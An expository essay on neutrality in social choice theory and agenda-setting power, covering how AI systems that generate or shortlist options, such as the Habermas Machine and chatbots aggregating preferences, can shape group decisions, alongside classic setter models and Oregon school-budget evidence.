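# Neutrality among options when AI systems choose the options

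## What does neutrality among options require?

Neutrality is a fairness condition from social choice theory, the field of economics and philosophy that studies how a group can turn many individual preferences into one decision. A voting rule is neutral if it treats all the options alike, so that the result never depends on what an option is called or which option is already in force. Most voting rules in ordinary use are neutral. But the condition applies only to how a group counts votes over a list of options that somebody has already drawn up, and whoever draws up the list can have a large influence on the outcome. Language models now help draw up such lists. For instance, developers train language models by asking people to choose between answers that a language model often wrote.

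An option is one thing the group could choose, such as a policy, a statement or a chatbot's answer. Researchers call options "alternatives" or "candidates", and use the words broadly. *Voting Procedures* (Brams and Fishburn, 2002) counts bills, budgets, job applicants and jury verdicts as candidates. The menu is the set of options that people get to judge, and the proposer is whoever decides what goes on it. Each voter fills in a ballot, which may name a single option or rank them all. A profile records which ballot each voter cast. A voting rule takes any profile and returns a winner, or several winners in a tie.

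### Treating voters alike and treating options alike

Anonymity requires a rule to treat all voters alike. If two voters exchange ballots, the result stays the same, so the result can depend only on how many people cast each kind of ballot. A committee whose chair breaks ties violates anonymity, and so does any body that gives some members' ballots more weight.

Neutrality is the matching condition for options. Write P for a profile, f for the voting rule and π for a renaming of the options, such as one that swaps the names a and b. The rule is neutral if, for every profile and every renaming,

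f(π(P)) = π(f(P)).

Neutrality requires that renaming the options on every ballot and then counting gives the same result as counting the original ballots and then renaming the winner. Suppose three people vote for a, two vote for b, and a wins. Swapping the names on all five ballots gives b three votes, so a neutral rule must now elect b.

A rule that requires a two-thirds majority to replace an incumbent fails this test. If 60 of 100 voters back the challenger, b, against the incumbent, a, then b falls short and a stays. If the names on the ballots are swapped, 60 voters back a, and a stays again, although neutrality would require b to win. Rules of this kind usually favour the default, which is whatever happens if the group rejects every proposal. That isn't always a defect. The philosopher List, in *Social Choice Theory*, gives the example of a jury, where the presumption of innocence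 deliberately favours one verdict.

### May's theorem

With only two options, neutrality goes a long way towards settling which rule to use. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, proved that simple majority rule is the only rule for two options that meets four conditions:

- It gives a definite result (possibly a tie) for every possible profile.
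- It is anonymous.
- It is neutral.
- It is positively responsive: if an option was winning or tied and some voter then moves towards it, that option wins outright.

*Kenneth O. May*, a set of lecture slides by Hansen (2009), gives the short proof. Anonymity means that only the totals matter. Suppose the totals are equal and the rule elects *a*. If we then swap the names on every ballot, neutrality requires *b* to win. But the totals haven't changed, so the result can't change either, which is a contradiction. Equal totals therefore produce a tie. By positive responsiveness, one extra vote for *a* breaks the tie in *a*'s favour, and further votes keep *a* ahead. The same argument applies to *b*.

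May's theorem needs all four conditions. For each one, Hansen gives a rule that violates only that condition. Counting one voter twice violates only anonymity, and the two-thirds requirement violates only neutrality. A rule that declares a tie unless the voters are unanimous violates only positive responsiveness.

May thought that the two-option case also covered longer lists, because a group's choice could be built from its preferences over pairs. The economist Kenneth Arrow replied, in a passage that Hansen quotes, that this works only if the group's preferences are transitive, meaning that a group that prefers a to b and b to c also prefers a to c. Otherwise, choices from pairs don't determine choices from larger sets. Arrow added that many quite different rules satisfy May's conditions when there are more than two options.

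### The menu comes first

The renaming π only shuffles names within a fixed set. Brams and Fishburn show this by writing a voting rule as a function of two inputs, the menu and the ballots cast on it. They call a rule "locally neutral" if it passes the renaming test within each menu. A "globally neutral" rule also treats any two menus of the same size alike, so if voters rank the options on one menu just as they rank the corresponding options on another, the winning options must also correspond. Neither version restricts which menu the voters get.

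Theorists deliberately leave out the question of how the options are chosen. Brams and Fishburn say at the start that they will not discuss how candidates get nominated or how agendas form. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), Arrow's problem arises "only after some alternatives and people have been fixed".

A small example that goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785 shows how much this leaves open. Three voters rank three options, from best to worst, as a-b-c, b-c-a and c-a-b. A proposer picks two of the options, and the voters decide between them by majority.

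| Menu | Votes | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| a and b | 2 to 1 | a |
| b and c | 2 to 1 | b |
| a and c | 2 to 1 for c | c |

Majority rule is neutral on each of these menus, and it is also globally neutral, since the option with two votes wins whatever its name. But whoever chooses the pair can still determine the winner. A proposer who wants c offers c against a, and one who wants a offers a against b. This is agenda-setting power, the ability to change the outcome by changing the menu, its order or its wording while people's preferences and the voting rule stay the same. An individual voter cannot counter it by voting strategically because, as Brams and Fishburn note, nobody ever does better in a majority vote between two options by voting against their real preference.

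The example contains a majority cycle, in which one majority prefers a to b, another prefers b to c, and another prefers c to a. Putting all three options on the menu doesn't resolve it. If we rename a as b, b as c and c as a on every ballot, the ballot a-b-c becomes b-c-a, b-c-a becomes c-a-b, and c-a-b becomes a-b-c. The result is the same three ballots, cast by different voters. Anonymity then requires the same result as before, while neutrality requires the result with its names changed. Only a three-way tie satisfies both, so an anonymous and neutral rule cannot favor any option on the full menu. A proposer who cuts the menu to two options breaks that tie by choosing which two to keep.

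One might hope that this power disappears when majorities don't cycle. Some of it does, but a proposer can still leave things out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* has an example with 21 voters and four options (in capitals here, to keep them apart from the options above):

| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 3 | A, B, C, D |
| 5 | A, C, B, D |
| 7 | B, D, C, A |
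| 6 | C, B, D, A |

C beats A by 13 votes to 8, B by 11 to 10 and D by 14 to 7. An option that beats every other option in a majority vote between the two is a Condorcet winner, and many people think a good rule should elect it whenever it exists. If the proposer leaves C off the menu, B beats both remaining options and looks like the clear favourite, and the ballots don't show that a majority would have preferred C. If the proposer offers only A and D, D wins by 13 to 8, even though all 21 voters rank B above D.

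Unlike in the cycle, the proposer's power has a limit here. A loses 8 to 13 against each of the other options, so no choice of pair can make A the majority winner. That limit depends on the voting rule. Under plurality voting, where each voter names one option and the most votes win, A wins on the full menu with 8 first places. The Borda count, a points system, elects B from the same rankings. A rule that elects the Condorcet winner wherever there is one elects C. All three rules are neutral.

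### Conditions that compare menus

If neutrality doesn't constrain the menu, another standard condition might, most obviously Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives. In its usual form, this condition requires the group's comparison of two options to depend only on how individuals compare those two.

Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, argue that Arrow's framework contains two separate requirements. Independence of irrelevant alternatives, as they define it, requires that the group's ranking of the options on a fixed menu not depend on what people think of options off the menu. Menu independence, which Arrow assumed without stating it as an axiom, requires that removing an option from the menu not change how the group ranks the rest. They state neutrality as a further condition, and in their version the options are still renamed within a fixed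 set of all possible options.

They then describe two neutral rules, each of which breaks one of the two requirements. Both rules score each person's strength of preference from 0 for their worst option to 1 for their best, and add up the scores. One rule takes each person's worst and best options from the menu, and the other takes them from all the options that are possible in the setting.

A made-up case shows the difference. Two people slightly prefer x to y and would find another option, z, dreadful. A third person strongly prefers y and considers x and z equally bad. If the menu is x and y, the menu-based rule gives x a score of 2 and y a score of 1, so x wins. If z is added, it becomes the zero point on the first two people's scales, and their score for y rises from 0 to, say, 0.9. The totals are then 2 for x, 2.8 for y and 0 for z, so y wins. Whoever added z has changed the winner,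 even though nobody ranks z first and it finishes last. The rule that uses all possible options would choose y in both cases, but only because it counts people's opinions of z even when z isn't on the menu, which independence of irrelevant alternatives forbids.

It isn't obvious that either requirement is worth keeping in full. Peitler and Schlag borrow an example from Amartya Sen in which someone declines the last apple in the basket but would take one if there were two, because what is polite depends on the options available. They use a case from David Pearce against independence of irrelevant alternatives. Four of five children prefer x to y because x gives them 1,001 toys instead of 1,000, while the fifth child dies under x and lives under y. Comparing x and y with outcomes that aren't on offer can show how lopsided the stakes are, which votes on x and y alone cannot.

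Neither requirement takes away the proposer's power. Majority comparison meets both in the three-voter example, because the majority's comparison of a and b depends only on what voters think of a and b, and it stays the same whether or not c is present. The proposer can still choose the winner because the majority's preferences are not transitive. A rule that was also transitive would have one fixed ranking of all the options for any given set of preferences, and the highest-ranked option on the menu would always win. A proposer could then gain nothing by adding a losing option, such as z above or a clone (an option so like another that every judge ranks the two next to each other), but could still leave the highest-ranked option off the menu.

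Peitler and Schlag, following Arrow, prove that no rule can satisfy both requirements while also being anonymous, respecting unanimous preferences and producing a consistent group ranking.

### Training a language model on human comparisons

Much of the behaviour of current chatbots comes from a process that looks a lot like a long series of two-option votes, called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, describe the basic version. Developers show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. From many such comparisons they fit a reward model, which gives each answer a numerical score. A common assumption is that the probability of a person preferring one answer to another depends only on the gap between their scores: it is 1/(1 + e^(−gap)),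 so equal scores mean a 50% chance. The developers then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. In this role the model is called the policy, and one can think of it as a probability distribution over the answers it may give to each prompt. Since a policy trained on scores alone can drift towards strange text that the reward model happens to overrate, developers usually also keep a frozen earlier version, the reference model. Training then maximises

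average score − β × (departure from the reference model),

where β sets how strongly the penalty holds the policy back. There are many variants. Some skip the separate reward model, and others have an AI system make the comparisons, guided by written principles.

In the terms used above, the people comparing answers are the voters, the answers are the options, and the menu usually has two entries. If each answer had its own adjustable score, the fitting step would be neutral, because swapping two answers throughout the data would swap their scores. This holds only roughly for a real reward model, which is a neural network that generalises from the text of the answers. Choosing the menu is a separate step. Conitzer and colleagues report that the answers are typically either handwritten or sampled from the language model, and they find it unclear what the full set of options should be. It could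 be every possible answer to the prompt, every probability distribution over answers, or every possible setting of the network's internal parameters, though they consider the last unworkable. In practice people judge the few answers in front of them, and when those answers are samples from the model that the judgments will train, that model is also the proposer.

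## Where do AI systems choose the options people judge?

Chatbot training is one of several settings in which a language model supplies the options. *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2025) surveys projects that use large language models (LLMs) in group decisions, most of them from the year or so after GPT-4 appeared in 2023. Some projects use a model to summarise what people have said or to run the discussion. Others use it to stand in for individual voters by predicting their views, or to combine many opinions into a joint statement. Joint statements are the clearest case of a model proposing options, because the LLM can write new ones that more people may endorse, whereas ordinary voting methods only measure support for a fixed list.

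### Six steps that affect the result

An AI system can shape a collective choice at six steps, and participants can see and contest much more at some steps than at others.

1. Putting the question. Participants can read the question, but usually not the questions that somebody rejected. The Recursive Public project, which Lazar and Manuali describe, gave people more say than most. Participants posted short statements about AI policy and voted on each other's, an LLM grouped the arguments, and the process produced a list of priorities for later discussion.
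2. Generating options. Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, used an AI interviewer to question people about workplace policy, and an AI model then wrote proposals from the interviews. A notice on the screen told participants this. They could vote against a proposal and explain why, but voting against a proposal doesn't put a missing one on the menu.
3. Discarding options. This is the hardest step to see, because a discarded option leaves no trace on the ballot. People sometimes do the discarding themselves. In another project that Lazar and Manuali describe, an LLM wrote policies from a discussion, and the organisers picked a subset for the public to debate and vote on. Participants can only contest the selection if the organisers publish what they left out.
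4. Wording and ordering the rest. Participants see the final text and order but not the alternatives. A record makes it possible to check later whether the order favoured anything. *Rules Before Oracles* (2026), a simulation study of software that selects arguments for people to read before an opinion poll, logs every list in the order shown, along with the settings in force.
5. Predicting preferences. Nobody can rate hundreds of statements, so software often fills the gaps. The discussion platform Remesh infers missing votes, as *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) notes. Participants can only correct a prediction if they can see it. Fulay and colleagues placed each person on a chart of predicted support, next to a control labelled "Disagree with prediction?".
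6. Picking the voting rule. If the organisers publish the rule and the ballots, anyone can check the count. If an LLM goes straight from people's preferences to a recommendation, there may be no stated rule to check.

Contesting the options an AI system chooses takes time. *Habermolt* (2026), which proposes AI representatives for participants, points out that people in AI-mediated discussions must still read, write and come back as the discussion changes.

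### How the Habermas Machine worked

Researchers at Google DeepMind tested a system in 2023 that used AI at nearly all of these steps. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) calls it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will reach agreement. The system had to write a "group statement" about a political question, one that the members of a small group would endorse as strongly as possible.

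The questions came mostly from a language model. The researchers wrote 175 examples and used them to prompt Chinchilla, a 2022 model, to generate 10,000 questions, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. They reviewed these for safety, ethics, clarity and the potential to start a varied discussion, and ended up with about 5,500.

For each question, up to five people privately wrote a short paragraph giving their opinion. A version of Chinchilla trained on group statements that earlier participants rated highly then generated 16 candidate statements from those opinions. A much smaller version, the "personalized reward model", predicted how each person would rank the candidates. It worked like the reward models used in chatbot training, except that its scores also depended on that person's written opinion.

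The system then ran a simulated election with the predicted rankings as ballots. It used the Schulze method, which compares options in pairs and elects the Condorcet winner, the option that a majority prefers to each of the others, if there is one. If the majorities form a cycle, the method compares chains of majorities, each as strong as its narrowest majority. Option A finishes ahead of option B if the strongest chain from A to B is stronger than the strongest chain from B to A.

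For example, suppose four voters rank three options a-b-c, two rank them b-c-a and three rank them c-a-b. Then a beats b by 7 to 2, b beats c by 6 to 3, and c beats a by 5 to 4. The chain from a through b to c has a strength of 6, while the direct majority for c over a has a strength of 5, so a finishes ahead of c. Option a also finishes ahead of b, because its direct majority over b has a strength of 7 and the chain from b through c to a has a strength of only 5. Option a therefore wins.

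The Schulze method is neutral among the 16 candidate statements. It also stops near-copies from splitting the vote, which mattered here because one model wrote all the candidates. Neither property affects which 16 statements the model writes.

The system repeated the whole procedure to get several winning statements before people voted. Participants then rated and ranked the statements, and the Schulze method picked a winner from these real rankings. Each person wrote a critique of the winner, and the system used the critiques to generate revised statements. Participants ranked those too, then chose between the initial winner and the revised one.

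Participants knew that an algorithm had written the statements, and they could rank them and criticise the winner. They didn't see the candidates that lost the simulated elections, so a large part of the process was hidden from them. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (Tessler and others, 2026) reports tests of the same system with parts removed, which found that the simulated election contributed most to the statements that groups endorsed highly.

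### What the trial found

In all, 5,734 people in the UK took part. One experiment compared the machine with human mediators in 75 groups of six. The researchers picked one member of each group at random as mediator, trained them, and promised them a bonus for each statement the group preferred. The other members saw one statement from the mediator and one from the machine, and preferred the machine's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, at about 126 words against 105, but participants endorsed them more strongly even when the researchers controlled for length. A separate panel of 155 raters found the machine's statements clearer and better at capturing the majority's view. The panel's ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority.

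Across three further samples totaling 1,692 people, participants preferred the statement revised using their critiques to the initial one between 64% and 68% of the time. They might have liked it more just because they had put work into it, so the researchers ran another experiment with 245 people. Everyone wrote critiques, but the machine used them for only some of the revised statements. Groups ranked those statements higher than the ones revised without critiques.

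People's opinions also converged. In the three larger samples, the majority's lead over the minority within a group grew by about eight percentage points on average, and in one of these samples the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Opinions did not converge among 372 people who only read and rated each other's opinions. They did converge similarly in the rounds where a human mediator's statement beat the machine's, so the effect may come from mediation in general.

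Tessler and colleagues measured how much weight minorities got by converting opinions and statements into numerical positions between "agree" and "disagree". Minorities made up 29% of a divided group on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. This is evidence that the machine didn't simply favor the majority, at least for questions that can be reduced to a single scale.

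The researchers also held a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people who matched the UK population on age, ethnicity and several other characteristics. They found some evidence that groups' opinions moved in the same direction on five of the nine questions. For example, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK rose from 39% to 51%. This could be because the language model's statements were slanted in that direction. The researchers calculated what share of the statements fell on the "agree" side of each group's median opinion, and found no significant link between this share and changes of opinion. A test of this size could still have missed a small effect.

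We can learn little from these results about the set of options people were given. The 56% figure comes from comparing the machine's statements with the mediator's, and a group that prefers the machine's statement might prefer a third that neither of them wrote. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* acknowledges that the original system had no mechanism for producing a diverse or representative set of candidates and only prevented exact repeats. It recommends that the candidates reflect the mix of majority and minority views in the group. It also suggests showing people their predicted rankings so that they can correct any errors, partly because language models may predict less accurately for people who write in non-standard English.

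Generating more candidates may not be enough. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) ran a version of the Habermas Machine on a newer model, Gemma 2 9B, with 1 to 50 candidates, and found no clear improvement as the number grew. On one automated measure, where lower is better, the machine scored 15.54 with one candidate, 15.55 with 50, and worse at every number tested in between. No human participants judged these statements, so this isn't a replication of the trial. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* reused data from the virtual assembly to recheck its own findings about which opinions to show people, so it isn't a replication either.

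Other critics object to the machine's goal. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but sees problems with using it to generate consensus. As *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises the argument, Habermas did not think deliberation should be structured to end in consensus. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the tool gives humans a secondary role.

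These objections concern the first step, because an instruction to find common ground rules out some kinds of statement before anyone has written an opinion. Tessler and colleagues partly anticipated this, noting that a group statement can record a range of opinions and that people may endorse it as the outcome of a fair process without agreeing with all of it. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) adds that a different prompt could have the machine highlight disagreement instead. The designers, rather than the participants, would still be choosing the prompt.

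### When nobody specifies the voting rule

The Habermas Machine had a fixed rule, but two people who ask a chatbot to pick a restaurant for them probably won't specify a rule. In *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, Du (2026) tested how the language models GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus handle such requests.

Du used two established rules as reference points. The additive rule adds up the ratings for each option and picks the highest total. The "least misery" rule takes the lowest rating that each option received from anyone, and picks the option for which this is highest. One of the test cases shows how they can disagree:

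| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First user's rating | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Second user's rating | 4 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 6 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Lowest rating | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

The additive rule picks C, which the second user loves and the first user dislikes. The least-misery rule picks D, which both users find tolerable. Both rules are neutral, so neutrality gives no reason to prefer either.

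The main test used 1,200 cases in which the two rules disagreed. Half had random ratings from 0 to 10, and half had real ratings from pairs of users of the film website MovieLens. Each model received every case in three versions. In one, the user asked for a recommendation without mentioning how to combine the ratings. In another, the user told the model to choose a reasonable method itself. In the last, the user told the model not to decide how to trade off the two people's preferences, and to check first whether different approaches could lead to different choices.

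When given no instruction about the method, the models gave a single recommendation in 93% to 98% of cases. The table shows the percentage of recommendations that matched the additive rule. Nearly all the others matched the least misery rule.

| Model | Random ratings, method not mentioned | Random ratings, model told to choose | Film ratings, method not mentioned | Film ratings, model told to choose |
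|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5 | 79.2 | 55.6 | 58.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.9 | 52.8 | 26.9 | 40.5 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 59.2 | 81.0 | 60.9 | 86.0 |

When Du told the three models which of the two rules to apply, they picked the correct option in all 1,500 trials, so the differences in the table don't come from bad arithmetic. Given the same two people, ratings and five options, the recommendation often depended on the chatbot.

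The table doesn't show that each model has a fixed rule. GPT-5.6 Sol matched the additive rule almost always on random ratings but only slightly more than half the time on film ratings. Rerunning the same prompt changed the recommendation in 8% of cases for GPT, 20% for Claude and 10% for Qwen. Even when a recommendation matches a rule, the model may not have applied that rule internally.

By contrast, when users kept the decision for themselves, only one of 3,600 responses gave a single recommendation. In nearly all the others, the model explained which approach led to which option and asked the user to choose. The models were still willing to make recommendations, and when both people had the same favourite, they recommended it in 83% to 100% of cases. So users can easily contest the choice of rule, provided they know there is a choice to make. Each case had two people, five options and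 explicit numerical ratings, which is much tidier than real requests, where people rarely state their preferences so precisely.

The power to choose the rule differs from the power to set the agenda, because here the options stayed the same and the way of counting changed. A system that writes the options and also recommends one has both powers.

### Power without intention

Political scientists were writing about the power to choose the options long before language models existed. In *The Semisovereign People* (1960), E. E. Schattschneider called the definition of the alternatives the supreme instrument of power. He thought opponents can rarely agree on what the issues are, because whoever defines the conflict also determines how people divide over it, and therefore who is likely to win. He also argued that every form of political organisation favours some conflicts and suppresses others.

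Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz developed this into a criticism of how their colleagues measured power. Researchers such as Robert Dahl had studied open disputes over public decisions and recorded who won. In *Two Faces of Power* (1962), Bachrach and Baratz replied that people also exercise power by limiting public debate to issues that are harmless to them. They describe a university teacher who resolves to attack a long-standing policy at the next faculty meeting, and then says nothing. The teacher might fear seeming disloyal or expect to be the only one who objects. The minutes would show no disagreement, and a researcher who counted votes would conclude that nobody had used power.

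Bachrach and Baratz explicitly included people who create or reinforce such barriers unconsciously. The same reasoning applies to a language model even if it has no aims, because it can create or reinforce barriers simply by tending to write some things more often than others.

Suppose a model draws 16 statements independently, and each has a 5% chance of expressing a certain compromise. The chance that none of them expresses it is 0.95^16, or about 44%. If the chance per statement is 1%, the compromise is missing about 85% of the time, and if it is 20%, about 3% of the time. The compromise will therefore often be left out of the vote, even if the group would prefer it to every other option.

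Ordinary training can produce such a skew without anyone intending it. The Habermas Machine's generator learned from statements that earlier participants had rated highly, which would tend to make it write more of whatever those participants liked. Its design also limited the skew, because the generator received the opinion of everyone in the group, and 96% of the group statements fell within the range of the group's own opinions on the agree-disagree scale. A model that writes options from a short prompt has no participants' opinions to work from.

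Human proposers have habits and blind spots too. Lazar and Manuali argue that the biases of many human summarisers are likely to cancel out over enough cases, while one model can handle far more cases and repeat the same bias in all of them. They also note that LLM summaries tend to capture common points well but miss rare and important ones, such as a few people's warning that a policy will seriously harm them. The comparison is a little generous to humans, since officials in one ministry may well share blind spots. But a group can replace a chair whose agendas look one-sided, while a model's slight bias across thousands of separate discussions is harder to notice in any one of them.

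### Should AI systems propose options in democratic decisions?

Lazar and Manuali conclude that LLMs should be kept well away from formal democratic decisions. Their main worry is that people who lose would have less reason to accept the result. Someone who loses a majority vote can see how the ballots led to the result, but nobody can inspect how an LLM turns everyone's opinions into a consensus statement, and another run might produce a quite different one. In a high-stakes decision, people would also have an incentive to manipulate the model through the text they submit. Asking participants to approve the result afterwards helps somewhat, but they might have preferred a different set of statements.

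This objection applies more to some parts of the Habermas Machine than to others. The Schulze method is an explicit algorithm, and anyone with the participants' real rankings can repeat the final count. The earlier steps, in which one model writes the candidate statements and another predicts how people would rank them, are opaque. A losing participant could verify that the winning statement beat the others on the screen, but not that the right statements were shown.

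The case for AI mediation rests largely on scale. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* points out that a human mediator can compete with an AI in a group of five but could not combine a thousand opinions. The paper proposes dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of 10. The system would look for common ground at each table, then among clusters of 10 tables, and finally among the clusters. Participants could read the statements at every level, which would make it easier to catch a summary that misrepresents the ones below it, but they still wouldn't see what the system had considered and dropped.

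The paper also stresses that the AI's statements are only proposals, which participants can criticise, revise or reject. How much this protects them from a skewed set of options depends on what happens after a rejection. The skew does limited harm if participants can write their own statement and put it to the vote. But if they can only send a critique back to the same model, they depend on that model to write the option they want.

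Some evidence suggests that a well-designed system can help people accept decisions they disagree with. Fulay and colleagues ran a randomised experiment in which 181 people all encountered decisions that went against their stated preferences. Those who could explore other participants' predicted positions and hear recordings of their experiences rated the process as more legitimate and reported more trust. However, a process can seem fair to people who have no way of knowing which proposals the AI left out.

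Lazar and Manuali also doubt that politics lacks options. They expect people in a sufficiently open debate to propose a wide enough range by themselves. They suspect that some AI-written statements attract support because they are vague enough to hide disagreement, and that the friendly, low-stakes setting of the experiments helped. The trial can't settle this because its participants endorsed the statements without having to live with a policy that followed from one.

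If Lazar and Manuali are right about this, AI systems can add little to the options in an open debate, but they could still remove many of them. A government that replaced an open call for proposals with a model's shortlist would lose the variety that makes new options unnecessary. Lazar and Manuali would rather use LLMs in the informal public sphere, where people look for information and argue with each other outside official procedures. A model can help there by translating, simplifying or finding relevant material, and anyone who dislikes its selection can still look elsewhere.

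## How much power does a sole proposer have?

The rules of many votes let only one person or body make proposals. Voters can accept or reject a proposal, and what they will accept depends on what happens if they reject it. Political economists call such a proposer an "agenda setter" and have studied the position since the 1970s, mostly with committee chairs and school officials in mind.

### One proposal, take it or leave it

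*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models a single vote on how much to spend on a public service. An official proposes a budget, and everyone votes yes or no. If the budget fails, spending goes to a default that the law fixes in advance, such as zero or last year's amount. The official knows what voters want and prefers as much spending as possible. Romer and Rosenthal have in mind someone like a school superintendent who believes in the value of schools, so the motive need not be selfish.

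The simplest version assumes that voters judge a budget only by its distance from their own ideal amount. Let m be the ideal of the median voter, q the default and p a proposal above the default. A voter is closer to p than to q if their ideal lies above the midpoint, (p + q)/2. If ties count as support, a majority votes yes whenever the median voter does, so the proposal passes if

m ≥ (p + q)/2, or equivalently p ≤ 2m − q.

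When the proposer's ideal, s, lies above m and the default, q, lies below it, the proposer gets the smaller of s and 2m − q. If m = 50, q = 20 and s = 90, the result is 80, because 80 is as far from the median voter's ideal as the default is. If the default rises to 45, the result falls to 55.

| Default | Highest proposal that passes | Result if the proposer wants 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 90 |
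| 20 | 80 | 80 |
| 45 | 55 | 55 |
| 50 | none above the default | 50 |
| 70 | none above the default | 70 |

In the last row, a majority would vote to cut spending from 70 to 50, but only the proposer can suggest it. Two candidates competing for votes would each offer a budget of 50, whatever the default was. Voters facing a sole proposer gain nothing by holding out for a better offer, because no one else can make one. With a default of 20, the median voter is no better off than if the proposal had failed, and everyone whose ideal budget is below 50 is worse off.

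The proposer's own preferences matter as much as the default. A proposer who wants 55 gets it whether the default is 0, 20 or 45, and 55 is close to what the median voter wants. A monopoly over proposals therefore does the most harm when the proposer wants something unusual and the default is bad.

Romer and Rosenthal's own results don't assume symmetry. They show that if the default is below the median ideal, lowering it further can never reduce the budget that passes. In one of their examples, a highway department wants to replace an old bridge, and three residents vote on the cost of the new one. The worse the old bridge, the more the department can spend. If the old bridge is bad enough, all three residents would prefer a smaller budget than the one that passes. A standard cost-benefit analysis would recommend the same new bridge whatever the state of the old one, as long as a new bridge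 was worth building.

Attempts to control spending can therefore increase it. When Romer and Rosenthal were writing, the US Congress was considering a bill to review government programmes from a base of zero every five years. They warned that the bill could increase the budgets of agencies that control their own proposals. Few legislators would let an important programme disappear, so they might approve a larger budget than they wanted rather than leave the programme with nothing. For the same reason, most voters can be better off if an official may raise some tax without asking them.

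### Oregon's school budgets

Oregon was a good test of the model because its school districts had very different defaults for an almost arbitrary reason. A district could spend a certain amount without a vote, based on its 1916 spending plus roughly 6% a year, but needed voters' approval to spend more. In many districts the amount was zero, and current officials could not change it. If the median voter always got their way, these differences shouldn't have affected spending.

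*If at First You Don't Succeed* (Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal, 1982) studied 111 districts that voted on school budgets in 1971. The researchers estimated that a default budget below about $211 per student was too low to run the schools. Officials in districts just below this threshold proposed budgets about 14% higher than those in districts just above it, after the researchers adjusted for income, the cost to taxpayers and the number of children per household. Closure was a real threat, since schools in some districts closed for several months after voters rejected the budget.

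Districts also received state grants, which averaged $229 per student and which they would have kept even if the vote failed. Ladha and colleagues estimated that voters overlooked about 97% of this money. This made the default look worse than it was, which strengthened the threat. As a result, an extra dollar of state aid led to roughly an extra dollar of spending rather than to lower local taxes.

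The results fit the threat of closure better than they fit the exact formula. Above the threshold, proposals were about 1.8% higher for each 10% increase in the default, whereas the formula predicts lower proposals. Ladha and colleagues point out that the predicted direction is unclear when officials don't know who will vote.

Officials also made mistakes. A proposer who knew exactly what voters would accept would never lose, but 42 of the 111 districts lost the first vote. The law allowed further attempts, and 25 of the 42 passed a budget on the second try, 13 on the third and four on the fourth. The researchers estimated that asking for $50 too much per student reduced the expected yes vote from 53.5% to 44.6%.

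Officials showed little sign of learning from defeat. Of the 42 who lost the first vote, 16 proposed the same budget again, three asked for more, and only ten cut their budget by more than 2%. They may have had a good reason to hold firm. Ladha and colleagues cite Rubinfeld's 1977 study of a Michigan district where an identical budget passed on the second attempt, after more women with school-age children came to vote. As school closure gets closer, the people it would hurt most have more reason to vote, so a proposer can sometimes win by proposing the same budget again.

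A comparison between districts can't fully separate the effect of the default from other differences, since places that spent a lot in 1916 may have been unusual in other ways. From 1987 to 1990, a change in the law gave Oregon a "safety net" that set the default at no less than the previous year's spending in dollars. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal (2017), in *The twilight of the setter?*, used this change to test the model again and found that the safety net sharply limited officials' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the default.

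The model also suggests that such a reform would preserve any increase the official had already won through the threat. Suppose a default of 20 has led voters to approve 80, and the law then makes 80 the new default. The official can no longer threaten voters with a low default, but the budget stays at 80 because only the official could propose a cut. Inflation would still reduce its real value over time.

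### A sequence of votes

A proposer who can hold several votes has more to work with, particularly if the majority's preferences form a cycle. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, use a small example with four policies, which they call w, x, y and z. The proposer ranks them in that order, with w best. Three voters rank them as follows:

| Voter | Ranking, best to worst |
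|---|---|
| 1 | z, w, x, y |
| 2 | x, y, z, w |
| 3 | y, z, w, x |

The default starts as z, the proposer's least favourite policy. In each round she puts one policy to a vote against the current default, and the winner becomes the default for the next round. The winner of the final vote takes effect.

Suppose the voters are myopic, so each votes for whichever of the two policies in front of them they prefer. Starting from z, the proposer offers y, then x, then w, and each beats the one before it by 2 to 1. After three votes she has her favourite policy, w, even though all three voters prefer z to w.

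The political scientist Richard McKelvey showed in 1976 that if the range of possible policies is rich enough, a proposer facing myopic voters can usually find a chain of majority votes from any starting point to any policy she likes.

*Agenda Influence and Its Implications* (1977) describes how Michael Levine and Charles Plott tried to steer a real decision in this way. They belonged to a flying club that had to choose a new fleet of aircraft, and they helped design the agenda for the meeting. The agenda split the choice into a series of votes, each of which ruled out some of the remaining fleets. The club chose the kind of fleet they had planned for. Because they had no second club voting under a different agenda for comparison, they followed the meeting with laboratory experiments. They controlled what each member of a small committee wanted by paying members different amounts depending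 on which option the committee chose. Changing the agenda could change the decision even when the payments stayed the same. The subjects did not question whether the agendas were natural, which is worrying because a series of sensible-looking questions doesn't look like an exercise of power.

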